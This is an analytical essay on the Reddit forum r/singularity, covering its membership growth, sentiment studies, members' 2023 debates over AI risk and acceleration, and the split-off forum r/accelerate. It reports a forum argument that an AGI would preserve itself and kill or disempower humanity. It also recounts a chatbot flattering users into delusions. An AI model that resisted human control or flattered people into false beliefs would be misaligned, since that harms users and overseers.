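# r/singularity and what it shows about opinion on AI

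## From a small forum to four million members

r/singularity is a forum on the website Reddit about artificial intelligence and where it may lead. It opened on 28 January 2008 and had about four million members in late 2026. Reddit's word for such a forum is subreddit. Each one covers a single subject and has its own rules, and the volunteers who enforce those rules are its moderators. The "r/" is just the start of its address.

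The name refers to the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that if AI research produces a system with human-level intelligence, that system could itself develop AI that is better than human. The mathematician I. J. Good first stated the idea in 1965. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later based his argument on the exponential growth of computing power and predicted the singularity for 2045. Most versions of the story have two milestones, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

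People who take all this seriously disagree about how fast to develop AI. Some worry mainly about alignment (called "the control problem" in older posts), the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Their opponents may call them doomers, a usually dismissive word for people who think AI is likely to cause catastrophe. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. Their best-known online movement is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which a few pseudonymous Twitter users started in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a charitable movement in which fear of AI catastrophe is common. Accelerationists use "decel" as an insult for anyone who wants to slow AI down. Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, a list of forums that resemble r/singularity, includes one with about 31,000 members whose description begins "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs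 aren't welcome!"

r/singularity had no such entry test, at least in the rules on its page in spring 2024. Those asked people to stay on topic, to prefer discussion, to be respectful and not to advertise. The description above them committed the community to two beliefs: that superintelligence will arrive "in the near future", and that people ought to take deliberate action so that it benefits humanity. An accelerationist could sign that, and so could somebody who lies awake over alignment.

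The opening date comes from a table in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), by Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, a study of posts in 39 subreddits. A forum called r/AGI opened on the same day, but its users wrote 4,534 posts between the end of November 2022 and the end of June 2025, compared with 77,729 in r/singularity. An early start and a good name therefore don't explain much of r/singularity's growth.

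Researchers have described r/singularity in at least two ways, both of which seem fair. In *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023), Qi, Pan and colleagues classed it as a technology forum for their sentiment analysis, which uses software to sort texts into positive, neutral and negative. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) includes it in a sample with forums about AI girlfriends, mental health, Islam and Buddhism, as a place for speculative questions about the future of humanity.

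The forum's size makes it attractive as a bellwether, a group whose opinion matches or moves ahead of that of a larger population. Whether it is one depends a good deal on how its members came to join and how Reddit chooses which of their posts people see.

### How Reddit works

Alexis Ohanian and Steve Huffman founded Reddit in 2005. By early 2024 it had 76 million visitors a day and more than 100,000 communities, according to OPB's *Meet RDDT* (2024). Most users write under pseudonyms.

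Anyone with an account can join, or subscribe to, a subreddit for free. Tom's Guide's *What Is Reddit and How to Use It* explains that joining changes what appears on that person's front page. Joining does little else, and members who lose interest can stop looking at the subreddit without leaving it.

Account holders can also vote each post and comment up or down, and the votes determine what other people see. Visitors without an account get the "Hot" order by default, which roughly lists the posts with the highest scores over a recent period. Readers can switch to other orders, such as "controversial", which *What Is Reddit?* describes as putting posts with many votes in both directions at the top.

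Ranking posts by votes can make a modest majority look like a consensus. Suppose a hundred people vote on every post, with sixty upvoting hopeful posts about AI and downvoting gloomy ones, and forty doing the reverse. Every hopeful post ends up at plus 20 and every gloomy one at minus 20, so a visitor who looks only at the top of the page would conclude that everybody there is hopeful. Real voters skip most posts, so the effect is weaker in practice, but in the same direction.

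Moderators are the other filter. They set the rules for their own community, while Reddit enforces sitewide rules. A new rule, or a new moderator with firm views, can change the look of a forum in a week even if none of its members have changed their minds.

### The membership figures

The Hive Index, a directory of online communities, publishes the number of members r/singularity gained each year. It credits the analysis to GummySearch, a tool for researching Reddit. The running total below adds up those gains, so it leaves out anyone who joined before 2013.

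| Year | Members gained | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 2014 | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| 2015 | 5,000 | 19,000 |
| 2016 | 5,000 | 24,000 |
| 2017 | 5,000 | 29,000 |
| 2018 | 8,000 | 37,000 |
| 2019 | 17,000 | 54,000 |
| 2020 | 33,000 | 87,000 |
| 2021 | 42,000 | 129,000 |
| 2022 | no entry | |
| 2023 | 1.6 million | 1.73 million |
| 2024 | 1.8 million | 3.53 million |
| 2025 | 342,000 | 3.87 million |
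| 2026 (to November) | 223,000 | 4.09 million |

Growth had picked up before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The yearly gain doubled in 2019 and nearly doubled again in 2020, but these gains were small compared with those that followed. People who joined before 2022 make up about one in thirty of the present members, and more than four in five joined between the start of 2022 and the end of 2024. Those who shared the old forum's culture are now a tiny minority, though they may post more than the newcomers do.

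The missing figure for 2022 is annoying because things were about to change, but we can put a limit on it. Notifier's list, in a copy from January 2026, gives r/singularity 3,809,357 members. If the gains in the two biggest years are rounded down as far as possible, to 1.55 and 1.75 million, the listed gains through the end of 2025 total about 3.77 million. That leaves at most about 40,000 people for 2022 and all the years before 2013 combined. So either The Hive Index included 2022's growth in its figure for 2023, or growth in 2022 was much like growth in 2021.

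Other readings of the counter fit the series well. Qi and colleagues gave a membership of over 955,000 in mid-2023, which falls between 129,000 at the end of 2021 and 1.73 million at the end of 2023. The forum's own page showed 2,264,966 subscribers in about late April 2024, close to the figure of around 2.3 million expected from the table. At the end of the series, the sum is slightly higher than The Hive Index's own total of roughly 4.0 million, but an error of two or three percent doesn't matter here. These checks can't catch a fault in Reddit's own counter, because all the figures presumably come from it.

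People kept joining at the same pace or faster for at least a year and a half after ChatGPT's first few months. If 955,000 people had joined by June 2023 and 1.73 million by December, then around 775,000 joined in the second half of that year. In 2024, an average of 900,000 joined every six months. The yearly gain then fell by about 80% in 2025.

### What a member count leaves out

In September 2025 Reddit stopped showing member counts to ordinary users because, it said, subscriber numbers "were often a measure of a subreddit's age and not current activity" (Tubefilter, 2025). It now shows two weekly figures instead. "Visitors" is the number of different people who came to the forum in the past seven days, averaged over 28 days. "Contributions" is the number of posts and comments from the past seven days, excluding any that have been removed. Moderators can still look up the old total, according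 to Dexerto's *Reddit removes subscriber counts to better show subreddit activity*. Everyone else has to rely on third parties such as The Hive Index.

Age does not explain r/singularity's member count well, because nearly all of its members joined after the forum turned fourteen. The wider complaint about member counts does apply, since the count includes people who no longer read the forum and omits those who take part without joining. Reddit told Social Media Today and other outlets that, in most cases, people don't need to be members of a community to post or comment in it.

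Most members of r/singularity probably don't take part in its discussions. Qi and colleagues described the forum's 955,000 members as people who "actively engage" in conversation about the singularity, but their own data make this hard to believe. Over six months, they collected 6,797 comments by 2,674 people from r/singularity, more comments than from any other forum in their study. They only gathered material that matched a list of AI keywords, so the true number of commenters was surely higher, but it would have to be more than 350 times as large for the description to be right.

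Pessianzadeh and colleagues counted 77,729 posts on r/singularity over 31 months, or about 82 a day. The forum gained more than three million members over roughly the same period. Its post total was close to that of r/MachineLearning, which has a more technical subject, and about a fifth of that of r/ChatGPT.

r/ChatGPT is also the forum where somebody has looked at the relation directly. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 and found that the number of posts did not rise with the number of subscribers. The posts came from 89,346 people, who wrote 1.53 each on average, and the median poster posted once. On a typical day about half of the posts came from people who had never posted there before. Only 32 users had written more than 50. If r/singularity works the same way, its front page isn't the product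 of a small clique, but it isn't the voice of a stable membership either. It would be more like a queue of strangers, each of whom felt strongly enough about something to write it down once. Nobody should lean too hard on the comparison, because a forum about a product attracts people with a login problem, and they have less reason to come back than people waiting for the singularity.

Evidence from older forums supports the same conclusion. ARRG, a research group at the University of Alabama, compared subscriber counts with numbers of comments in 20 of the largest subreddits. In some, commenting had fallen off in a way that the group took as a sign of a forum "past its prime". In others, the number of comments rose and fell from year to year in ways the group could not explain.

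Weekly visitors would be the better measure for r/singularity, but there is only a loose upper limit on them. Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* lists the top 20 subreddits by weekly visitors on 20 November 2025, excluding those with adult content. r/singularity is not among them, and the last subreddit on the list had 4.7 million. r/singularity therefore had fewer than that, but the number could have been three million or a hundred thousand.

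### Why the growth was steep, and why it slowed

ChatGPT is the most obvious explanation for the surge, but none of these studies asked people why they joined r/singularity. The timing fits, and Pessianzadeh and colleagues describe a general jump in public attention to generative AI after ChatGPT's release. The forum's growth collapsed in 2025, however, when ChatGPT's own growth had yet to slow, according to Dai and colleagues. That makes the collapse hard to attribute to a shortage of new chatbot users.

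Google is a second possible cause of the growth. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a change to Google's search rankings favoured discussion forums, and Reddit's audience grew from 132 million visitors in August 2023 to 346 million the following April. These months fall within r/singularity's period of fastest growth. The change probably helped, since a large forum on a popular subject would be likely to get some of the extra traffic. But the figures cover Reddit as a whole and don't show how many visitors joined any forum.

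Reddit's own recommendations are another possible explanation. For years the company automatically subscribed every new user to a small set of default subreddits, which greatly inflated their subscriber counts. In February 2022, according to Contrary Research, it launched Discover, a feature to show users communities they might enjoy. On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Reddit said it was using machine learning to personalise what people see from the moment they open the app. A system like that could easily have sent a million people to r/singularity and then, after some adjustment, stopped. None of these accounts mentions r/singularity, however, so the explanation is plausible but no measurement supports it yet.

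The slowdown is harder to explain than the surge. Reddit itself kept growing, though more slowly. Sherwood News reported that it had added 31.2 million daily users in twelve months, a rise of 47%, which would have brought it to about 98 million in autumn 2024. About a year later, the company reported 116 million. Reddit's yearly gain had therefore fallen by some 40%, from 31 million to about 18 million, while the gain at r/singularity fell by twice that percentage.

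Reddit's decision to hide member counts in September 2025 can't be the main cause either, because growth had already slowed by then. Even if all of that year's 342,000 new members had joined before September, that would be about 43,000 a month, compared with an average of 150,000 a month in 2024.

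## Optimism and disputes over AI risk, 2023 to 2024

The best early evidence of what r/singularity's members thought about AI comes from Qi and colleagues, who collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits between ChatGPT's release and 8 June 2023. r/singularity supplied about a fifth of them, and r/technology came second with 2,440. The results are now dated, because r/singularity then had less than a quarter of its present membership and GPT-4 was new.

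The researchers searched for fourteen terms, including "AI", "GPT" and "Midjourney" but not "AGI" or "singularity". A regular who argued only about when AGI would arrive might therefore be missing from the data, so the sample can't be used to calculate the forum's participation rate. Comparisons between forums are safer because the researchers used the same terms for all of them.

### Measuring the mood

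Qi and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to classify each comment as positive, neutral or negative. They gave the model no worked examples and set its "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary, to zero.

Two of the researchers then labelled 200 random comments by hand, settled their differences and compared the result with the model's labels. The model's F1 score was 0.7. F1 combines precision (how often the model was right when it used a label) with recall (how many of the comments that deserved the label got it):

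F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1, and 0.7 means, very roughly, that the model classified seven in ten comments correctly. The humans also disagreed with each other on some comments. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.63. That means they agreed on about three in four comments, if chance alone would have made them agree on a third. A random sample of 200 comments would include only about 40 from r/singularity, too few to tell how accurately the model classified that forum's jokes and slang.

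Qi and colleagues report that positive comments outnumbered negative ones in r/singularity, as they did in r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, r/ArtificialInteligence and the stock-trading forum r/wallstreetbets. They found the opposite in r/Futurology, r/technology, r/artificial, r/aiwars and r/slatestarcodex, a forum that grew up around a blog whose readers often discuss AI risk.

The paper's formula, however, can give a forum a higher positive score than negative score even when its negative comments outnumber its positive ones. It divides the forum's positive comments by all the positive comments in the sample, and does the same for the negative ones. Suppose the whole sample had 10,000 positive and 15,000 negative comments, and r/singularity wrote 2,200 and 3,000 of them. The forum would score 22% on the positive side and 20% on the negative side, despite having 800 more negative comments than positive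 ones. The paper discusses its results as if it had compared the two kinds of comment within each forum, and perhaps it did. Under either method, r/singularity was more positive about AI than r/Futurology or r/technology, and I would trust that ranking more than any claim about whether most of a forum's comments were positive or negative.

Speaking positively about AI is also different from wanting it developed faster. In one of the paper's examples of a negative comment, the writer complains that GPT-4 only tosses words around and that AI is "just another marketing buzzword". Someone that unimpressed has little reason to want a slowdown. In r/singularity itself, by contrast, a member wrote in February 2023 that AI is "humanity's most important creation", then argued that it would probably kill everyone.

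The study also gives slight evidence that forums like r/singularity were more heated as well as more hopeful. A program that counts emotional words found a more positive tone in seven "tech-centric" forums than in three others, and no measurable difference in negative tone. It also found more words for both positive and negative emotions in the tech-centric group, with a clearer difference for negative emotions. About 44% of that group's comments came from r/singularity, so it must have strongly influenced the result, but the researchers did not report it separately. They also put r/Futurology in the non-tech group, which seems odd.

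Nothing comparable exists for 2024. *Analysing the Public Discourse around OpenAI's Text-To-Video Model 'Sora' using Topic Modeling* (2024) pooled 2,000 highly voted comments from r/singularity and four other forums, so it doesn't show which topics came from r/singularity. Twenty-two posts from about one day in late April 2024 give some sense of the forum. They included news of Moderna using OpenAI's tools to develop medicines and a quotation from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about curing every disease. One member hoped that AGI would sort an enormous collection of photographs. Another wanted conversations with AI to have the same legal protection as conversations with a doctor. None of the posts called for slower development.

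### Aligning AGI and building it anyway

Threads from early 2023 are more useful than sentiment scores for understanding why members held their views. The threads' surviving Reddit scores are a dozen points or fewer, so the threads show which arguments people made but are poor evidence of how many agreed.

In January 2023 PhilosophusFuturum defended transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing through technology, against a member who suspected it was a substitute religion. PhilosophusFuturum began by remarking on the opponent's username and dislike of AI art. The opponent asked whether Stephen Hawking, who had also warned about AI, was a Luddite too.

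After that the argument improved. PhilosophusFuturum agreed that a misaligned superintelligence could destroy civilisation, and added that many of the people working on the control problem were transhumanists. The user thought it more practical to solve that problem because AGI was coming anyway, arguing that governments regard AI as vital to national security, so each would expect the others to cheat on a ban and would keep developing it. The user also claimed that every past attempt to stop innovation permanently had failed, "a 100% fail rate".

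That last figure is too high. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996 and, as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person since. The point about rival governments is stronger, but it shows only that a ban would be difficult to agree on and enforce.

The opponent replied that wealth piles up at the top and big technology companies already dominate, and that power would concentrate among AI agents in the same way, until everyone else lived at the mercy of whichever AI came first. PhilosophusFuturum answered that technology is "the great equalizer", arguing that a middle-class person today lives better than a medieval king and that Africans drove out European armies once they had guns of their own. In the same way, PhilosophusFuturum argued, a weaker superintelligence might still be able to kill a stronger one. This argument is not very reassuring, and PhilosophusFuturum seems to recognize this,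 since the comment ends by worrying that ordinary people could build dangerous AIs and viruses that no government could contain.

In this thread, the enthusiast for the singularity also insisted on alignment. Other members treated enthusiasts and alignment supporters as rival camps. In late February 2023 MistakeNotOk6203, a self-described former accelerationist, wrote about having once thought that alignment people "just didn't get it". MistakeNotOk6203 had for a time ignored Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, because other users called him a doomer. MistakeNotOk6203 then noticed that those users offered no other rebuttal.

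The post assumed AGI before 2040 and perhaps before 2030, which its author took to be the common view on the forum. Its argument had five steps:

1. An AGI will want to accomplish something.
2. It has to keep existing to accomplish it.
3. It will therefore try to preserve itself.
4. Humanity is the only real threat to its existence.
5. It will therefore disempower or kill humanity.

The third step relies on instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with very different final goals will share some intermediate goals, such as survival.

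A member called NoidoDev denied the first four steps and answered the fifth with "We'll see." NoidoDev argued that an AGI would want only what people told it to want, and could always report that a task was impossible. Gordon_Freeman01 replied that somebody would certainly give an AGI a task, since that is its purpose, and that it would need to keep existing to finish nearly any task. NoidoDev compared the AGI to an employee, who would tell the boss that a job couldn't be done rather than destroy mankind to do it. Gordon_Freeman01 said that the employee holds back out of care for humanity, which an AGI might not share. NoidoDev finally answered that an AGI would behave like that only if its makers gave it absolute goals, and that even then it would not have the power.

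I think this exchange raises the two central questions, whether people can avoid building such a system and whether it could win. Another member, Baturinsky, answered the first by arguing that nobody knows how to program an AGI reliably not to hurt people, and that sooner or later somebody reckless will run one at home without safeguards. The original post addresses the second less fully. It mentions nanotechnology, robots and an engineered pathogen, but its five steps cover only the motive for killing people, not the ability to do it.

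The most popular reply, with 12 points to the post's 11, came from MrTacobeans, who noted that existing models did nothing until somebody typed something and said this left "a very large safety gap for now". That described ChatGPT fairly well in February 2023 but was less true of later AI agents. Another member recalled a three-year-old daughter skipping down a wet road to avoid hurting the worms, and could not see how a superintelligence would fail to understand what she understood. But understanding that worms get hurt is different from caring about it, a distinction Gordon_Freeman01 had already made about people.

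Some members didn't mind the prospect of human extinction, or pretended not to. TheSecretAgenda, who thought AI might be better for the planet, wrote "We had a good run" in a comment that got 8 points. Another comment, which called the replacement of humanity "a natural flow", ended with a score of minus 1.

Others were tired of the subject. Cryptizard complained of dozens of posts making the same case within a couple of days. MistakeNotOk6203 admitted to adding nothing new, but replied that accelerationists had spread their view by repeatedly posting that AGI was good, so the other side might as well do the same. A few days of posts may therefore be a poor guide to the forum's mood, since a handful of determined people and a podcast interview with Yudkowsky could evidently dominate the forum for that long.

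### The cost of delay

The plainest case for speed appeared in a thread that Smellz_Of_Elderberry opened in late January 2023. A member called SoylentRox predicted that AGI would master biology well before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, let it treat anyone. SoylentRox expected hundreds of millions of people to die in the meantime and advised readers to try not to be among them. According to SoylentRox, the FDA's slowness over Moderna's covid vaccine had similarly "cost millions of lives".

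Northcliff quoted the remark about Moderna and laughed at the whole forum. SoylentRox answered that the vaccine's formula had not changed between design and approval. According to SoylentRox, its designers had picked the target protein from a model of the virus and had good reason to expect success the first time, so immediate approval would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. The previous comment had put the number in the millions, and nobody in the exchange mentioned the difference.

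The argument has some merit. If AI can cure diseases, then during each year of delay people die whom it could have saved, and these deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can name the people who would have lived. But it took a trial to show that the formula needed no changes, and many well-designed drugs fail their trials. SoylentRox was also complaining about drug regulators, and the complaint supports a case against slowing AI only if AI is unlikely to kill more people than it cures, which is disputed.

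Accelerationists often extend the same reasoning to ageing and to compulsory work. Users elsewhere on Reddit were less hopeful in this period, at least about work. Qi and colleagues found that comments about job automation leaned negative across their whole sample.

### The pause letter

In late March 2023, more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing more powerful AI (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Yudkowsky thought the proposal was too weak and called for a complete shutdown.

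Beepboopbop8 started a thread on r/singularity titled *My case against the “Pause Giant AI Experiments” open letter*. In it, TemetN wanted to prioritize the lives AI could save. GorgeousMoron called this facile, arguing that nobody knows how many people the technology might kill if developers pursue it to the end, and asked for realism instead of optimism or pessimism.

TemetN replied that people already knew an unusual amount about the risks and benefits. In TemetN's view, the good outcomes required little more than avoiding bottlenecks, while Yudkowsky's position depended on a chain of assumptions that the record of earlier technologies did not support. TemetN also asked whether investing in the field was really more dangerous than leaving it to companies working piecemeal. That is a good question, and it shows that an opponent of the pause could be unhappy with how companies were developing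 AI. The appeal to earlier technologies is weaker, because their record is little evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence would differ from them.

GorgeousMoron's next comment was a long statement in the voice of a language model, calling for the model's "complete eradication" and a law against ever building it again. Its reasons were that AGI might turn into superintelligence within weeks or months, and that people tend to react to such threats too late. This is the clearest demand for a permanent stop in any of these threads, though it is at least half a stunt. The only reply was a joke about the username.

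### Altman's dismissal and the departures from OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Many people outside the company saw this as a fight between accelerationists and effective altruists worried about safety. Know Your Meme's *Firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI* reproduces an r/singularity post, with 355 points and 142 comments, in which a user placed the blame elsewhere.

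Its author, Bakagami-, asked how Adam D'Angelo could be on the board at all. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, which ChatGPT threatened. Quora also owned Poe, where people could build their own chatbots and earn money from them, and OpenAI had just announced a similar service. Bakagami-'s theory was that D'Angelo had everything to lose from OpenAI's success and needed only to win over Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to remove Altman. Bakagami- suspected the other two outside directors of similar conflicts of interest but admitted knowing nothing about them.

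The post defends Altman by accusing someone else of commercial self-interest, and does not mention safety research. Its theory now looks weaker, since D'Angelo kept his seat on the board after Altman returned. Fortune (2024) considered it clear afterwards that safety had divided the board, but in a memo that Know Your Meme also describes, OpenAI's chief operating officer denied that the dismissal had to do with safety practices. Members of r/singularity therefore had some reason to look for another explanation that weekend.

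Six months later, in mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on how to keep superintelligent AI under control. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company dissolved the team within days.

The Daily Dot (2024) described how r/singularity reacted to the resignations. Posters wondered whether OpenAI had drifted from its mission, and pointed to its softer line on military uses and its lobbying against open-source AI. One poster, Mirrorslash, thought these were the real reasons for the resignations and dismissed the rumour that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Mirrorslash wrote that the company had used that story to advertise itself and to frighten people, to build momentum for "regulatory capture", in which rules are written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Mirrorslash thought this would keep the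 benefits of AGI from everybody else.

The Daily Dot also quotes Analog_AI, who saw the top safety people "quitting or perhaps being squeezed out" and called it bad news. This view is compatible with that of Mirrorslash, who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of exploiting fear but had no complaint against Sutskever or Leike. A company could play up the dangers of AI to politicians while neglecting the staff who worked on them.

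Neither poster had yet seen Leike's explanation. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* quotes his 17 May statement that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. This fits Analog_AI's guess fairly well for Leike. Sutskever, however, said publicly when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

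## r/accelerate and the split among AI enthusiasts

By spring 2025, AI enthusiasts who were tired of arguing with doubters had their own forum, r/accelerate. Latin Times (2025) describes it as a pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative to "more skeptical tech forums" such as r/singularity and r/Futurology, but does not name a founder or give an opening date.

r/singularity is a strange forum to call sceptical. In 2023 its comments were more positive about AI than those in r/Futurology or r/technology, and a year later its description still promised superintelligence in the near future. But scepticism is relative, and the forum may also have changed. Convolutions, a commenter on LessWrong, a website where many people worry about AI risk, found r/singularity "much more safety-pilled" than six months before, meaning that its users took the dangers more seriously. That is one person's impression.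 Still, Convolutions welcomed the change, while r/accelerate's founders presumably did not, so people on opposite sides seem to have noticed the same thing.

### Who may come in

Notifier's list of forums similar to r/singularity includes two unnamed ones that bar people for their opinions. The one that bars "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs" had 30,911 members. It may well be r/accelerate, since no other openly accelerationist forum on the list is close to that size. The other had only 125 members and bars neutrals as well as decels. Its description says that r/singularity and three other forums became "overpopulated", presumably with the sort of people it bars, and calls the forum a pro-singularity, pro-AI alternative to them. Latin Times describes r/accelerate in almost exactly this way, but r/accelerate's moderators had banned more than 100 people for a single reason by mid-2025, which would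 be a lot for a forum of 125.

If the 30,911 members are r/accelerate's, it had one member for every 123 in r/singularity, which gained more than 30,911 people in an average week of 2024. It still attracted far more members than most small forums. Ten of the 20 forums on Notifier's list have fewer than ten members. The bigger ones include a transhumanist forum with 97,789 members and one about machine consciousness with 10,995. The text Notifier shows for these two doesn't mention any requirement that members hold a particular opinion.

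The forum's size also stands out because the wider movement was shrinking. *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, calls e/acc "for the most part, dead". It argues that believing in AI set accelerationists apart only until everybody agreed that AI mattered. A forum with an entry test might survive that change better than a loose movement on Twitter, because the test restores some of the distinction.

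Rules are common on Reddit. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 different ones from 5,225 communities for *Reddit Rules and Rulers*. Reddit accepts in its policy that not every community will suit everybody, and encourages people to find or create one that does. But a rule against decels goes further than most because it excludes people for what they want to happen in the world, however politely they ask for it.

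A member of r/singularity could call for a law against ever building AGI, as GorgeousMoron did in 2023. The same comment would presumably get its writer banned from r/accelerate, which has 30,911 members. It is harder to find an accelerationist view that r/accelerate allows and r/singularity doesn't, since r/singularity's 2024 rules let accelerationists argue for AI development at any speed if they were respectful. Accelerationists mostly use the separate forum to avoid replies like GorgeousMoron's.

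The wording also allows for some people who fear AI. PhilosophusFuturum thought a misaligned superintelligence could destroy civilisation, but expected AGI anyway and wasn't asking anyone to slow down. The moderators decide whether such a person counts as a decel.

### The people who had made a god

In 2025 a moderator of r/accelerate announced that the team had been quietly banning people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. According to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, the moderator put the number at "over 100" and had seen more of them that month. Latin Times adds that many of these users wrote of "spiritual truths" or "recursive AI". The forum called them "Neural Howlround" posters, after a term in a self-published paper about feedback loops in AI. (Howlround is the screech a microphone makes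 when it picks up its own loudspeaker.)

The moderator blamed large language models, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" that strengthen unstable and narcissistic personalities. Glazing is slang for flattery. A user brings the chatbot a grand idea and the chatbot praises it, so the user comes back with a grander one.

There was some reason to think so. EnterpriseAM's *The dark side of AI flattery* recounts that in April OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people too much. OpenAI said it had concentrated on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time. Delusions about technology are much older than chatbots. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin compares the new cases with those of people who thought that radios were listening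 to them or satellites were spying on them. Morrin thinks that chatbots, unlike radios or satellites, hold a conversation, show signs of empathy and reinforce what the user believes.

But the moderator also thought that there were far more "crazy people" than anyone realises, which implies that part of the cause lies with the users. If some of them would have believed something similar in 2015 about a different machine, then chatbots changed the subject of their delusions, and perhaps the strength, but did not create them. The number of bans doesn't show whether chatbots created the delusions or only changed them.

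The tally also doesn't show how common such beliefs are. Moderators judged strangers by their posts, and some posters may have been joking, writing fiction or just wrong about physics. Calculating a rate would also require a denominator, such as the number of people who posted in the forum over the same period, and the press accounts don't give one. The accounts also differ on the period. 404 Media reports that the moderators had banned over 100 people "already", while Latin Times says they did so "in recent weeks". EnterpriseAM's retelling puts the number at "well over 100".

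A count from r/accelerate may also be too high for AI users in general, because someone who thinks a superintelligence has just woken up in their chat window will naturally tell people who are waiting for one. But any count of posts also misses the many believers who never post. EnterpriseAM describes a man who thought that ChatGPT was giving him "the answers to the universe", and the public knows about him because his wife wrote about it on r/ChatGPT.

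The rise that month is also hard to interpret. More flattering software could have caused it, but these delusions also began to get attention in early May, and moderators who have just heard of a problem tend to look harder for it. OpenAI's own data, published that autumn, are a better guide to scale. They suggested that hundreds of thousands of its users showed possible signs of mania or psychosis in a given week, though ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause them.

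The announcement is still some evidence, because moderators who want AI developed as fast as possible have little reason to advertise that it is driving people mad. They also used harsher language than most critics do. The post shows how sentiment analysis could mislead, since software would probably have scored it as negative about AI despite the moderators' enthusiasm for it.

### How the average can move when nobody changes their mind

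In an invented example, a forum has 100 regular writers, each with a fixed level of hope about AI between 0 and 10. Thirty are enthusiasts at 9, forty are neutrals at 6 and thirty are sceptics at 3, so the average is 6. Twenty of the enthusiasts then start a new forum and stop writing in the old one. Ten neutrals follow them, and so do five sceptics who like to argue. The new forum's moderators ban the sceptics and later the neutrals, all of whom go back to the old forum.

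| Stage (invented figures) | Writers in old forum | Average hope | Writers in new forum | Average hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 100 | 6.00 | none | |
| After the departures | 65 | 5.31 | 35 | 7.29 |
| After the ban on sceptics | 70 | 5.14 | 30 | 8.00 |
| After the ban on neutrals | 80 | 5.25 | 20 | 9.00 |

The average across all 100 people is 6 at every stage. But someone who studied only the old forum would report that its users had become more negative about AI, and someone who studied only the new one would report growing excitement. Both forums' averages rise in the last step because a neutral user's score of 6 is below the new forum's average and above the old forum's.

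The general rule is short. If a share *f* of the writers leave, and their average hope is *d* where the whole forum's was *m*, the forum's average changes by

−*f* × (*d* − *m*) / (1 − *f*)

The size of the effect depends on how many people leave and how much their views differ from the average member's. If all 30,911 members of the forum on Notifier's list had quit r/singularity, and they were three points more hopeful than its average member, r/singularity's average would have fallen by about a fortieth of a point, which no survey would detect. The effect could be many times larger among those who post there, since people who join a forum for accelerationists are probably keener than most to post. It could also be close to nothing, because joining one subreddit doesn't mean leaving another.

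Voting can magnify the effect of losing a small number of members. In the earlier hypothetical, sixty hopeful and forty gloomy voters gave every hopeful post a score of plus 20. If 25 of the hopeful voters leave, hopeful posts end up at minus 5 and gloomy ones at plus 5. The top of the page turns from hopeful to gloomy, although none of the remaining 75 people have changed their minds.

This gives at least three explanations for what Convolutions noticed. r/singularity's users may have changed their minds, which is how Convolutions understood it ("looking at the facts"), the most enthusiastic users may have left, or newcomers may have brought different opinions. Newcomers seem more likely than departures to have made a large difference, because about 3.4 million people joined in 2023 and 2024. To distinguish between these explanations, one could follow the same accounts over time and see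 whether their comments became gloomier. On r/ChatGPT, where the median poster posted once, there would be few accounts to follow, and r/singularity may have the same problem.

Bans can move a forum's average mood away from what its moderators would like. r/accelerate banned users who thought they had created a god. They were, in a sense, its most enthusiastic users, so banning them probably made the forum a little more sober.

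### Whether to keep the decels out

The obvious argument for such a rule is that people can't discuss anything while others insult them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It used a language model to label about 336,000 posts from 25 subreddits. Posts counted as toxic if they were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way likely to make a reader leave the discussion. It grouped r/singularity with r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI and r/ArtificialInteligence as general AI forums, and 4.4% of the group's posts were toxic. Most of those attacked AI systems or companies, so an enthusiast browsing the group's posts would have seen little personal abuse.

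Posts in the study's four pro-AI forums were much ruder, with 35.6% rated toxic, and two-thirds of the toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. However, 94% of the four forums' posts came from r/DefendingAIArt, which is about the particularly bitter quarrel over AI art, and the rate in the other three forums together was 9.8%. The overall rate is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that like-minded company is calmer. r/accelerate was not in the sample. The researchers searched for partisan forums with terms such as "AI art theft" and "poison AI", which would tend to turn up forums about art and scraping.

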